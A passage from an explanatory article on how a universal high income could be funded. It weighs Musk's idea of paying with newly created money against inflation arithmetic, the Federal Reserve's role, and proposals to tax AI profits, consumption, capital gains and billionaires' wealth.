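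If a $36,000 payment replaced Social Security, most retirees would have more cash, since the average retired worker now gets a little over $2,000 a month, but those with the largest benefits would have less. The government would save the nearly $1.7 trillion that Social Security cost in fiscal 2026 (Harring, 2026, *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026*), which would reduce the net cost of the payments from $9.7 trillion to about $8 trillion. Ending Medicare would save almost $1.1 trillion more, but older people would have to buy health insurance out of their checks, and many have conditions that make them expensive to insure.

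## Could the government pay with newly created money?

Musk's answer is, in effect, that nobody would pay, because the government would create the money and AI would raise output so fast that prices wouldn't rise. This can work in principle. An economy that produces more each year needs more money to keep prices from falling, and the government could send out the extra money as checks.

If the government paid every adult $12,000 a year with newly created money, the economy would have to grow by about 14% in the first year to keep prices steady. At $36,000, it would have to grow by about 41%. Both figures are far above the 4.3% annual rate at which the economy grew in the third quarter of 2026, which was a strong quarter.

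### Musk's argument

Musk argued in an April post that AI and robots would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money ...". In June he wrote on X, "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury", according to The American Bazaar (2026). He added that the US could eventually face deflation (falling prices) instead of inflation.

Musk defended the idea in July, when Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed him. In *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), she asks whether a universal income would need much higher taxes on capital. Musk answers that the Treasury "should just simply issue people checks". She asks where the revenue would come from and says that checks alone would cause inflation.

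Musk replied that such concerns would no longer matter in the future. He said inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services". If output rose by, say, a thousand percent, he argued, the government could "create money in the database" and prices would still fall, as long as money grew more slowly than output. He predicted that "deflation will be the issue, not inflation".

Beddoes said she was "perfectly willing to believe that" and asked how the country would get from its current angry politics to such a future. Musk did not explain. Earlier in the interview he had predicted that money won't matter in 2036, then conceded, "I guess between now and then you'll need money, sure." This suggests that the checks are meant for the years before money stops mattering.

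His argument about inflation is also weakest in those years because, by his own account, output is not yet outgrowing the money supply. Fortune (2025) reports that in late 2025 Musk guessed this would start to happen in "three years or less", which means by the end of 2028. In remarks transcribed by the quotation archive PolitiQuote, he said that AI "has not yet made enough of an impact on productivity" for it to happen.

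### The equation behind it

Economists express the link between money and prices as MV = PY.

- M is the money stock. A common measure, M2, counts cash, checking and savings accounts, small time deposits and retail money market funds. The Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures* put it at $23.5 trillion in October 2026. Only about a tenth of that was cash.
- V is velocity, the number of times a year the average dollar buys something newly produced in the country. YCharts' *Velocity of M2 Money Stock in the US* gives 1.409 for the end of 2025.
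- P is the price level, an average of the prices of everything the country produces.
- Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services produced in a year.

Both sides equal GDP in current dollars. The left side is the amount spent, and the right side is the value of what was bought. The equation always holds because statisticians calculate velocity by dividing GDP by the money stock. We can use it to predict inflation only if we also know how velocity will change.

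If velocity stays constant, inflation is roughly the growth of money minus the growth of output. When money grows by 6% and output by 4%, prices rise by about 2%. When output grows by 8% instead, prices fall by about 2%. This is Musk's argument, and the arithmetic is right. (His definition is a little off, since the ratio of money to goods relates to the level of prices, and inflation is how fast that level rises.)

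Musk leaves out velocity, which can change a lot. It typically falls in recessions, when people save more. In the year after the pandemic began, M2 grew by about a quarter as the government sent out checks and the Federal Reserve bought bonds. Consumer prices rose by less than 2% over that year, because people kept much of the money in the bank. Then they spent more freely, and inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. Supply shortages and energy prices also contributed, though economists still argue about how much. Since inflation can come after a delay, stable prices in the first year of Musk's checks would not prove him right.

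### How fast would output have to grow?

If the government created all the money for the payments, output would have to grow as fast as the money supply to keep prices steady. This assumes that M2, a broad measure of the money supply, starts at $23.5 trillion, that velocity (how often each dollar is spent) stays constant, and that nothing else changes the money supply.

| | $12,000 per adult | $36,000 per adult |
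|---|---|---|
| New money each year | $3.2 trillion | $9.7 trillion |
| Growth needed in year 1 | 14% | 41% |
| Growth needed in year 5 | 9% | 16% |
| Growth needed in year 10 | 6% | 9% |
| Output needed after ten years, compared with today | 2.4 times | 5.1 times |

The required growth falls over time because each year's checks add the same sum to a larger stock of money. But a fixed payment would fall further behind other incomes each year. If the payment grew with GDP, the economy would have to keep growing by about 14% or 41% a year.

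Banks also create money when they make loans, and M2 grew by 5.9% in the year to October 2026 without any universal payments. If that growth continued alongside the checks, output would have to grow by about 20% in the first year to keep prices from rising with the smaller payment, and by about 47% with the larger one. Allowing 2% inflation, the Federal Reserve's target, would lower each figure by only about two percentage points.

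Recent growth has been far below these rates. Output grew at an annual rate of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (chart in Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026), 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Consumer prices were still rising in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.1%.

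Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a more direct test of whether machines are producing more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. The third quarter alone looks better for Musk, because productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, and the labor cost of each unit of output fell, as it should before prices fall. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and manufacturing, where Musk's robots would presumably have an early effect, was slightly less productive than a year before.

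If output grew at its current 4.3% rate for a full year, the money stock could grow by about $1 trillion without raising prices, enough for a check of $3,800 per adult. But M2 grew by $1.3 trillion over the past year without any such checks, so ordinary bank lending already uses up that amount. The Federal Reserve could offset the new money by holding back lending, but then the checks would replace loans that borrowers would otherwise have received.

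Past growth is a poor guide if AI does what Musk expects. The thousand percent increase he predicts would make output eleven times as large as today's. He gave no date, but reaching it by 2036 would take growth of 27% a year. If the government created $9.7 trillion a year over that decade, and no other money was created, prices would fall by more than half. On these assumptions, Musk is right that deflation would be the issue.

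Even so, prices would rise by about 11% in the first year, because the money stock would grow by 41% and output by only 27%. Output growth would probably start below 27% and speed up as companies built more robots, so early inflation would be even higher. The smaller payment would avoid this inflation if output growth did start at 27%.

### The Treasury and the Federal Reserve

The Treasury pays the government's bills from an account at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. It fills that account with taxes and money it borrows by selling bonds. It doesn't create this money itself, although Musk talks as if it could. When the Treasury sends someone a check, that person's bank balance goes up, but the balance of the taxpayer or investor who supplied the money has already gone down. The money stock therefore stays about the same, unless banks themselves buy the bonds.

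Musk seems to miss this distinction. In the PolitiQuote transcript he says that the US is increasing the money supply "quite substantially" with deficits of around $2 trillion. Most of a deficit is borrowing, though. In the year to October 2026, the currency and bank reserves that the Fed issues grew by only about $0.1 trillion. (Reserves are the money that banks keep in their own accounts at the Fed.)

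Under current law, paying for the checks with new money would take three steps.

1. Congress passes a law that sets the payments and lets the Treasury spend the money.
2. The Treasury sells bonds to investors and uses the proceeds to send out the checks.
3. The Fed buys the same amount of bonds from investors and pays with reserves that it creates electronically.

The investors then have their money back, the recipients have their checks, and the money stock has grown by the amount of the payments.

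Congress has not taken the first step. Particle.news' *Musk Calls for 'Universal High Income' Checks to Offset AI Job Losses* found that neither lawmakers nor the White House had taken up the idea after the April post. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* says the checks are not on any legislative calendar.

The third step is up to the Fed. It can legally buy Treasury bonds only on the open market, not directly from the Treasury, and it decides how many to buy. Its legal goals are maximum employment and stable prices, not funding the government. If the Fed thought the checks would cause inflation, it could refuse to buy the bonds and raise interest rates. The government would still send the checks, but it would pay for them with borrowed money.

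The Fed showed no inclination to create money on this scale in 2026. Its July report, the first under its new chair, Kevin Warsh, discussed the money supply and highlighted rising inflation (Campbell, 2026, *Money supply features in first Fed monetary policy report under Warsh*). In November, Political Wire's *U.S. Economy Grew at Rapid 4.3% Pace in Third Quarter* (2026) quoted Axios as saying that strong growth and "stubborn inflation" could give the Fed more room to raise rates.

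Congress could change the law and order the Fed to fund the payments. But investors might then expect Congress to do so again whenever it wanted money, and demand higher interest to make up for the inflation they feared. The Treasury's one way to make money without the Fed is to mint coins, and the law sets no maximum face value for platinum ones. During past fights over the debt limit, some commentators proposed minting a trillion-dollar coin, but the Treasury rejected the idea in 2013.

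Created money also has a running cost, because the Fed pays banks interest on their reserves. Those reserves stood at about $3 trillion in October 2026, so a year of $12,000 checks would more than double them. Ten years of checks would add $32 trillion, on which the Fed would owe banks about $1.3 trillion a year at an interest rate of 4%. That is more than the government now pays in interest on the public debt. The Fed normally passes its profits to the Treasury, so taxpayers would bear this cost. The cost would be small if deflation pushed interest rates close to zero, but the plan would then depend on deflation again.

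In March 2025, while leading DOGE, Musk talked about government computers that could "make money out of thin air", according to Fortune (2025). A Treasury computer that sends payments doesn't create money, for the reasons above, but Musk now recommends something very like money creation to pay for a universal high income.

### What if prices did fall?

The Miami Herald gives the usual reasons economists worry about deflation: people put off purchases because things will be cheaper later, wages stall, and debts become harder to repay because each dollar owed is worth more. Fortune (2026) adds that deflation would increase the real burden of the national debt.

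That last worry applies less to the deflation Musk has in mind. When prices fall because people stop spending, as in the 1930s, incomes fall too, while debts stay the same. In Musk's scenario, prices fall because output grows faster than the money stock. Total income in dollars still rises as long as the money stock grows and velocity holds, so the national debt would shrink as a share of GDP. But that would do little to help a person who has lost a job to AI and still has a mortgage.

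Cheap goods don't help people who have no income. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla expects a deflationary decade and warns that deflation and job losses could deepen inequality. He responded to Musk's prediction that money won't matter with "only if the politics permits this great abundance", according to *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Creating money and giving it to people is a well-known remedy for deflation. Economists call it "helicopter money" because in 1969 the economist Milton Friedman imagined a helicopter dropping cash on a community. The best argument for Musk's plan is that if he is right about deflation, he is also right that the government could send out newly created money without causing inflation.

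The argument for paying with newly created money supports occasional checks better than a dependable income, because the amount the government could safely create would depend on each year's growth. If output grew by 10% and banks created no new money, the government could safely create about $8,700 per adult. If growth then slowed to 2%, it could create only $1,750. People who live on their checks need the same amount every month, and they would need it most if a recession made growth negative.

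Widerquist makes much the same objection. He accepts that Musk's prediction about inflation is possible but calls it "wishful thinking" to rely on it every year. He argues that at some point people who gained from the payments would spend more than the economy could supply, and the government would have to get wealthier people to spend less. He thinks a well-targeted tax would do this best.

A supporter of Musk could reply that the government should wait and impose the tax only if inflation appears, because a tax that discourages spending would make deflation worse. But Congress is slow to raise taxes, and inflation would reduce the value of the checks while it debated. The Fed can act faster by raising interest rates, though this mostly hurts people who need to borrow, and many rich people don't. A law could avoid the delay by tying the tax to inflation in advance. That would be sensible,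 but it is Widerquist's plan with a trigger, and the law would have to specify who would pay.

### Land, oil and slow robots

P is an average, and individual prices can move very differently from it. Machines can make more furniture, software and perhaps medical care, but not more land in Manhattan or on the California coast, so people with bigger checks would bid up its price.

A renter might spend $1,500 a month on rent and $1,500 on things that machines can make. If rent goes up by 40% and everything else gets 40% cheaper, the renter still spends $3,000 and is no better off, while the landlord collects an extra $600. A neighbor who owns a home outright and used to spend $3,000 on machine-made things now pays $1,800 for them. Measured by the renter's total spending, inflation would be zero, even though much of the benefit of AI would have gone to people who own property.

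Musk could answer that robots will make construction cheap, so cities can build taller and people can live well on cheaper land. That would help a lot where zoning laws permit it, but less where the land itself or a local council limits building.

A single scarce good, such as oil, can push up prices across the economy. In EconoFact's *Making Sense of Economic Cross Currents* (2026), a June discussion, Larry Edelman called oil prices the big factor in inflation at the time, but said it was too early to tell whether they would raise the prices of other goods and services. Better AI doesn't produce more oil within a few months, though it might help replace oil over many years.

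The same mismatch applies to Musk's robots. A check adds to spending within days, but extra output requires power plants, data centers and factories, which take years to build and use up workers and materials in the meantime. Musk told The Economist that electricity and cooling currently limit AI slightly more than the supply of chips does. Rogelberg reports that his humanoid robot, Optimus, has had multiple production delays. Abundance may still come, but it could easily come several years after the first checks.

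### Would people stop working?

*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, says Musk is "almost certainly right" that AI will push prices down. But it argues that AI won't cause mass unemployment, and that generous checks would, by giving people a reason to stay home just when they should be looking for new kinds of work. In terms of the equation, output would fall while the money stock grew, and both would raise prices.

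Reason points out that labor-saving machines have destroyed jobs for about 300 years while the total number of jobs has kept rising. It also uses the example of translation, where the journalist Timothy Lee found in 2023 that AI had lowered prices and people bought more, while translators specialized, used AI themselves or left the field. But the AI of 2023 could do far less than today's, and Musk's claim is about machines that do every job better than people. Reason replies that people like dealing with other people, which would probably preserve some jobs but perhaps not enough.

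The objection that people would stay home is stronger, at least for a large payment that arrives early. The economists in the Chicago Fed survey did not expect $1,000 a month to slow growth, but nobody has good evidence about the effect of $3,000 a month.

The best reply is that human work matters less to output as machines do more of the work. If a robot can do the job, the economy loses nothing when a person quits. Unlike taxes, newly created money also wouldn't take part of workers' wages to fund the checks. So Reason's objection applies mainly to the transition, when employers still need people and a high income would let many of them quit.

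### Who pays without a tax?

Creating money doesn't create goods. If output stays the same and some people can buy more, others have to buy less, and inflation determines who they are.

If the government created the money for $12,000 checks and output didn't grow, prices would rise by about 14%, and every dollar would lose about 12% of its value. M2 comes to about $87,500 per adult, counting the money that businesses hold. If wages kept up with prices, someone with exactly that much in the bank would break even, because the check would make up for the loss. Someone with $10,000 would come out about $9,300 ahead in today's money, and someone with $500,000 would lose about $50,000. The effect is the same as taxing money in the bank at 12% and sharing the proceeds equally.

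Some conservatives have long objected to money creation for this reason. Senator Ted Cruz and the former congressman Ron Paul regard it as taxation without representation, according to Fortune's 2025 article on Musk and the government's computers. Under Musk's plan, Congress would at least vote on the checks, but not on how much each person would lose.

Fast growth would make the cost much easier to bear, but would not remove it. If output grew by 14% and the government created no money, prices would fall and everyone's savings would buy more. If the government created $3.2 trillion for the checks, prices would stay level and savers would miss out on that gain, though they would be no worse off than before.

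The US government need never run out of money to repay its debts, because it borrows in dollars and the Fed can always create more. Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist who has advised India's prime minister, warned that a universal high income could bankrupt governments, according to Particle.news. That is wrong for the US in the literal sense, but it fits better for a country that borrows in a foreign currency or uses the euro, which it can't issue alone.

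But even a government that can always pay its bills can do great damage by creating money. Fortune's 2026 article explains that inflation would at first make the national debt easier to bear, but investors would then demand higher interest on new bonds, and the government's interest bill would soar. If the Fed created still more money to cover it, inflation would get worse. Sanyal is right that there is a limit, though in the US people would notice higher prices before the Treasury missed a payment.

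Inflation is also a poor way to collect money from the people who gain most from AI. It erodes the value of savings accounts, bonds and pensions that don't rise with prices. The owners of AI companies hold most of their wealth in shares, which tend to keep their value better over the long run because companies can raise prices. When Diamandis asked him about being a trillionaire, Musk said that his fortune was a percentage of the companies he had built and that "it's not, like, sitting in the bank account".

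## Could taxes on the rich and on AI companies pay?

Inflation mostly doesn't hurt people who own shares, but governments can tax them. The best-known proposal, a 5% yearly tax on billionaires' wealth, would raise enough in its first year to pay every adult $1,000 a month for about six weeks. Taxes on profits and capital gains have a larger tax base (the total amount that can be taxed). That base would grow if AI moved income from workers to owners, but some of the extra revenue would have to replace taxes that workers no longer paid.

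### Why AI could shrink the tax base

Taxes on wages provide a little under two-thirds of federal revenue. Payroll taxes bring in about a third of the total, and the individual income tax brings in about half. Wages are roughly two-thirds of the income people report on their tax returns. If they also accounted for two-thirds of income tax revenue, taxes on wages would provide 67% of the total. The true share is probably somewhat lower because people with high investment incomes pay a large part of the income tax.

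The government usually collects less tax when income goes to a company's owners instead of its workers. An unmarried worker who earns $80,000 brings in about $21,000 a year: $12,200 in payroll taxes, counting the employer's half, and $8,800 in income tax. If the employer replaces the worker with AI that costs almost nothing, its profit rises by about $86,000. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an effective corporate tax rate of 14.5%, from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. At that rate, the government collects about $12,500. Shareholders owe more when they receive dividends or sell shares, but they can put off selling for decades, and pension funds pay nothing.

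Most rich countries tax labor more heavily than capital, so Ieong, Saputra and colleagues warn governments in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* not to assume that growth from AI will bring in more revenue. OpenAI has given a similar warning about the taxes that fund Social Security and other benefits.

ITIF (2026), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, argues that AI will neither reduce labor's share of income nor destroy the tax base. Federal revenue did set a record in fiscal 2026. Wages can also keep rising while their share falls: if the share went from 50% to 40% while the economy doubled, total wages would still be 60% higher. But total wages could still fall if AI does most jobs, as Musk expects. In today's economy, halving all wages would cost the government about $1.8 trillion a year, roughly what Social Security costs, before counting the taxes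 owners would pay on their extra profits.

### Taxing spending instead of wages

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood work out which taxes a government should use as wages shrink. In their model, people differ in productivity and starting wealth, tax rates are flat and never change, and everyone receives an equal payment. As the share of income going to capital approaches 100%, the most a wage tax can raise approaches zero.

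They recommend that the government tax consumption first. A steady consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, because people pay it whenever they spend, wherever the money came from. It also doesn't penalize saving.

Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, or $21 trillion. A 15% tax on all of it would raise the $3.2 trillion needed to give each adult $12,000. Giving each adult $36,000 would require a rate of about 45%. Consumption taxes usually exempt some spending, such as rent and medical care, so the actual rates would be higher. At 15%, someone who spends $40,000 a year would pay $6,000 and receive $12,000, while someone who spends $80,000 would break even.

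Such a tax would take very little from the largest fortunes for a long time. A person with $800 billion who spends $100 million a year would pay $15 million a year. In theory, the government collects its share later, when the owner or an heir spends the rest, but people who live on the checks need the money now.

Korinek and Lockwood are more cautious about taxing capital and distinguish two kinds of profit. If an investor would build a data center for a return of 6% a year, that 6% is the normal return, and taxing it could stop the project. If the data center earns 30% because it has few competitors, economists call the other 24 points rent. The government could tax rent heavily and the investor would still build. In practice it is hard to tell rent from a reward for taking risks, since a company that earns 30% may be one of ten that tried, and the others may have failed.

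In their most distant scenario, AI systems own much of the economy and reinvest what they produce, so little of it reaches human shoppers. A consumption tax would then fail too, and the government would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%. Funding $12,000 per adult at that rate would require about $81 trillion of AI capital. The Dispatch put all US household wealth at $147 trillion at the end of 2023.

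The choice of tax also determines how much a universal income reduces inequality. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that giving everyone the same sum leaves the dollar gaps between them unchanged. The gaps do narrow in relative terms. With $12,000 each, incomes of $10,000 and $100,000 become $22,000 and $112,000. Closing the dollar gaps requires a tax that charges richer people more.

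### When could AI profits pay?

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has modeled how productive AI would have to become before its profits could fund $12,000 per adult. He takes the cost as 11% of GDP, from 2024 figures. The payments are affordable when

s × Θ × (1 − c) ≥ b

- s is the share of GDP that owners earn from AI and other automation.
- Θ is public capture, the share of that income the government collects through taxes or ownership.
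- c is the share that goes to operating costs, such as computing and electricity. Nayebi's main estimate is 60%, based on outside estimates of OpenAI's finances.
- b is the cost of the payments as a share of GDP.

Nayebi assumes that AI can automate 42% of tasks and creates no new ones, and that the work people still do limits how much the economy gains from automating the rest. If the government kept capturing 14.5%, as it does today, AI would have to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive as before AI. If it captured 33%, 3.2 times would be enough. The 3.2 figure ranges from 2.4 to 4.4 under different cost and substitution assumptions. Nayebi presents these as thresholds and does not forecast when AI will reach them.

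His assumptions also imply how much of GDP the owners of AI would have to earn, which the last column calculates.

| Public capture | Productivity needed | Share of GDP owners would have to earn |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% (US today) | 5.6 times | 190% |
| 22% (Norway's business tax rate) | 4.2 times | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japan's rate for large companies) | 3.5 times | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |

Owners can't earn 190% of GDP from production at home. If costs took 60% of AI income and the government captured 14.5% of the rest, it would keep 5.8% of AI income. Even if AI earned all of GDP, the tax would raise only about half of what the payments cost. The 5.6 figure is misleading because its formula puts no ceiling on AI's share of the economy.

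Several changes could make the payments affordable. Operating costs might fall, and the government could tax the chipmakers and power companies that receive that money. American AI companies could earn a lot abroad. The payment could also stay at $12,000 while the economy grew, which would reduce its share of GDP. But the calculation strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion that better AI won't fund a basic income unless the government collects a much larger share of the profits. A $36,000 payment would cost 30% of today's GDP, and even collecting 33% of the profits could not cover that under his cost assumption.

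Nayebi also finds that the payments would be easier to fund if a few companies dominated AI, because they would earn larger profits for the government to tax. He doesn't recommend monopoly, because it can shut out new companies and leave governments and users dependent on a few suppliers.

### The 5% tax on billionaires

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna introduced the Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act on March 2, 2026. It would impose an annual 5% tax on the net worth of people worth more than $1 billion. Net worth is everything a person owns minus debts, so billionaires would owe the tax even in a year when they sold nothing. The House version went to four committees.

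Berkeley economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2026) counted 938 American billionaires with a combined wealth of $8.19 trillion at the start of 2026. Assuming that 10% of the tax goes unpaid because of avoidance and evasion, they estimate that it would raise $368.5 billion in the first year, or 1.2% of GDP, and about $4.4 trillion over ten years.

Paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost $269 billion a month. The first year's tax would cover about 1.4 months of those payments, or two weeks if the payment were $36,000 a year. Shared equally, the tax would give each adult about $1,370 for the year.

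The billionaire tax would cover a larger share of a UBI's net cost than of its gross cost. It could supply a little under half of the 2.67% of GDP that Widerquist and Rossbach estimated as the net cost of a UBI just large enough to end official poverty, though other taxpayers would still face higher rates.

Sanders and Khanna propose something much smaller than a universal income. Every adult and child in a household making $150,000 or less would get a single $3,000 check in the first year, so a family of four would get $12,000. *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act*, their summary of the bill, puts the cost at $959 billion, about 2.6 times the first year's revenue. The government would have to borrow roughly $590 billion and repay it from later years' revenue.

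That cost looks too high. It would pay for 320 million checks, nearly one for every resident, but *Taxing all 938 billionaires at 100%* (Gioino, 2026) reports that about 74% of Americans would qualify. Checks for 74% would cost about $760 billion, still twice the first year's revenue. The sponsors have also committed the rest of the ten-year total to other programs, including $1.1 trillion to reverse cuts to health coverage and $856 billion for affordable housing, which would leave nothing for a second check.

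### Objections to the wealth tax

Garrett Watson and Alex Durante of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes, expect billionaires to avoid much more of the tax. In *How Much Revenue Would Senator Sanders' Wealth Tax Proposal Really Raise?*, they estimate avoidance at about 33%, assuming that each percentage point of tax shrinks reported wealth by about 8%. They also cite a lower revenue estimate by the tax scholar Kyle Pomerleau, who accounts for existing avoidance and stronger reactions to the tax.

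| Estimate | Ten-year yield | First-year yield | Months of $12,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saez and Zucman | $4.4 trillion | $369 billion | 1.4 |
| Watson and Durante | $3.3 trillion | $276 billion | 1.0 |
| Pomerleau | $2.3 trillion | $193 billion | 0.7 |

(The last two first-year figures assume that the yield falls in the same proportion as the ten-year total.)

Saez and Zucman reply that with only about 1,000 taxpayers, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could audit each one carefully. The bill would create a register of assets and give the IRS 1% of the revenue for enforcement. In their estimate for Senator Elizabeth Warren's wealth tax, they stress that avoidance depends on how lawmakers design the tax, which is a good reason not to treat 33% as fixed. But 10% looks optimistic for a tax this high, and the IRS would have to enforce it after losing staff during DOGE's cuts.

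It is unclear whether the bill would tax a billionaire's whole fortune or only the part above $1 billion. Watson and Durante read it as taxing the whole fortune, so someone with $1.01 billion would owe about $50 million and end up poorer than someone with $999 million, who would owe nothing. Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to bills, describes a tax only on wealth above $1 billion. That version would avoid the sudden jump in tax but raise about $326 billion in the first year, less than Saez and Zucman's estimate, which counts whole fortunes.

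Valuing the assets would be difficult too. In the weeks after its stock market debut, SpaceX's value rose to $2.6 trillion and then fell to $1.6 trillion, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Someone with a tenth of the company would owe $13 billion at the higher value and $8 billion at the lower. The bill would use values on December 31, so if the price fell before the tax was due, an owner would still owe tax on the higher value. Congress could fix this by using an average price over the year. Private companies are harder to value because their shares don't trade daily. For these, the bill would use valuation rules from the estate tax, the existing tax on large inheritances, and it offers a separate option for assets that are hard to value. Now that SpaceX is public, though, most of Musk's fortune has a market price.

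Emigration is a stronger objection to state taxes than to this federal one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, reports that by some estimates more than $1 trillion of billionaire wealth left California ahead of a vote on a one-time 5% tax. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, estimate that the one-time tax could raise about $100 billion, and that a yearly state tax would bring in substantial revenue even after some people left. A billionaire can escape a California tax by moving to Texas, but Americans owe federal tax wherever they live. Those who gave up their citizenship would pay an exit tax of 60% of their taxable wealth, about what the yearly 5% federal tax would take over 18 years. A young founder who expected the tax to last might still leave, and some people would leave before the law took effect.

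The hardest objection to answer is that the tax would reduce investment. A 5% tax on an asset that earns 5% takes the entire return, so Watson and Durante expect billionaires to save less and spend more. Saez and Zucman note that the wealth of the richest 400 or so Americans grew by 6.5% a year after inflation from 1982 to 2025, which would leave room for growth after the tax. But the members of that group changed over time, and those who dropped out had much worse returns than the group as a whole.

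Selling shares to pay the tax would change who owns a factory or a data center without destroying it. But if the buyers were foreign, some of the profits would leave the country and the tax base would shrink. A wealth tax also doesn't separate normal returns from rent, as Korinek and Lockwood do. Two people with $10 billion each would both owe $500 million, even if one earned a 3% return and the other 30%. A tax on exceptional profits would raise the same revenue with less harm to investment, if the IRS could identify those profits.

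European experience gives the objections some support. Only three European countries still have a broad wealth tax, and the most successful, Switzerland's, raised 1.2% of GDP in 2022. Saez and Zucman expect to raise the same share from fewer than 1,000 people, while the Swiss tax also applies to much smaller fortunes. This isn't absurd, because American billionaires are unusually rich and the rate would be far higher than Switzerland's, but no country has tried such a tax.

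The Supreme Court might also strike the tax down. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct tax" among the states by population, with an exception for income taxes. If a wealth tax counts as direct, billionaires in states with few billionaires would face very high rates. Supporters argue that a wealth tax isn't direct, and the Court has not decided the question.

### Amodei's and Khosla's taxes

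Amodei has not given a rate for his proposed tax on "relevant companies" or capital gains, so nobody can calculate how much it would raise. He expects that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity" (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). American corporations together earn a little over $4 trillion a year before tax, and funding $12,000 per adult from profits alone would take roughly three-quarters of that. AI profits would have to grow enormously before his tax could fund those payments by itself.

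It is also unclear whether a tax on AI companies would cover only those that develop AI, or also those that make chips or run data centers, or any employer that replaces workers with software. A company that spends everything it earns on new data centers may show little profit to tax. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on the unusually high AI profits of large companies, which would start only when data suggested that workers were losing out. The money would go to workers who have little wealth and whose jobs are exposed to AI. This avoids having to decide which tasks AI has taken over, but the payments would not be universal.

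Taxing the use of AI would be simpler, but ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) argues that this would slow companies' adoption of a technology that raises productivity. Korinek and Lockwood partly agree, and would tax AI services when consumers buy them but not when businesses use them to produce something else. A person would pay tax on a chatbot subscription, but a hospital would pay none on software that reads scans. This protects investment, but ordinary customers would pay much of the tax. ITIF considers changes to taxes on profits or capital gains a legitimate subject for debate, though it warns elsewhere that higher taxes on capital could reduce research spending and help China.

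Vinod Khosla would tax capital gains at the same rates as wages and use the money to exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax. The top rate on long-term gains is now 20%, compared with 37% on wages. If investors realized $1.5 trillion in gains a year and all of them faced the full 17-point increase, the government would collect about $255 billion more a year, roughly enough for one month of payments at $12,000 a year per person. This estimate is generous, since many investors would sell less.

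Khosla says the plan works without raising the overall tax burden because people who make more than $10 million a year pay 40% of capital gains taxes. That share doesn't show whether they would pay enough to fund the plan. Even if they did, the plan uses the revenue for tax cuts, which would not help people whose jobs had disappeared and who owed no income tax.

Both capital gains proposals would also not tax gains on assets that owners never sell. A founder whose shares rise from $100 billion to $110 billion owes no tax on the gain until selling them, and can borrow against them before then. If the founder dies before selling, the heirs generally owe no income tax on the gain. Congress could tax such gains every year or at death, but that would bring back the problem of valuing the assets. It would also meet strong resistance. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Biden's plan to tax unrealized gains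 pushed the investor Marc Andreessen to back Trump in 2024.

### Musk on taxing billionaires

Musk has argued since at least October 2021 that taxing billionaires can't fix the government's finances. Bloomberg quoted him then as saying it would make only a "small dent" in the national debt and that "Spending is the real problem". In 2023 he wrote that even a 100% tax on every billionaire "barely makes a dent in the national debt", and that the government would eventually have to tax everyone. Fortune repeated the 2023 quotation in August 2026, just after the debt reached $40 trillion.

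He is right that the money would not clear the debt. Taking all $8.2 trillion would pay off about a fifth of it, and at the current deficit the government would borrow that much again in about four years. But "barely a dent" is an exaggeration, and billionaires' wealth has grown as a share of the debt, from the 16% The Dispatch calculated when the debt was $34.6 trillion. The government would also struggle to raise the full $8.2 trillion, because selling that many shares at once would drive down their price.

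But paying off a debt is different from funding a yearly payment. Debt and wealth are amounts that exist at one moment, while taxes and checks are amounts per year. In an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, Zucman defends comparing fortunes with GDP to show how large they are, but points out that nobody would spend a whole fortune in a year. A government that takes 5% a year can keep collecting as long as the remaining wealth grows. So the tax could fund a modest payment indefinitely, even if it never paid off the debt.

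Musk's argument is stronger when applied to his own proposal. If the government took everything from all 938 billionaires, it could pay every adult $12,000 a year for about two and a half years, or $36,000 a year for ten months. It would then need another source of money. By Musk's reasoning, a high income funded by taxes would require a tax on nearly everyone, at least until AI made the economy much larger. Rothstein's remark that the owners of the machines must pay makes more sense for that larger economy than for today's.

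Common Dreams reported that Khanna replied to the April post by asking Musk whether he would pay "a modest trillionaire and billionaire tax" to fund checks. In July, Musk told The Economist that he was fine with paying "trillions in tax", but he seems to have meant existing taxes. Νιάκα (2026), in *Μασκ*, an article on a Greek business site, explains his reasoning: he pays about 45% in federal and state tax when he exercises and sells stock options, and the estate tax could take about 40% after his death. He has also said that he paid more than $10 billion in tax in one year.

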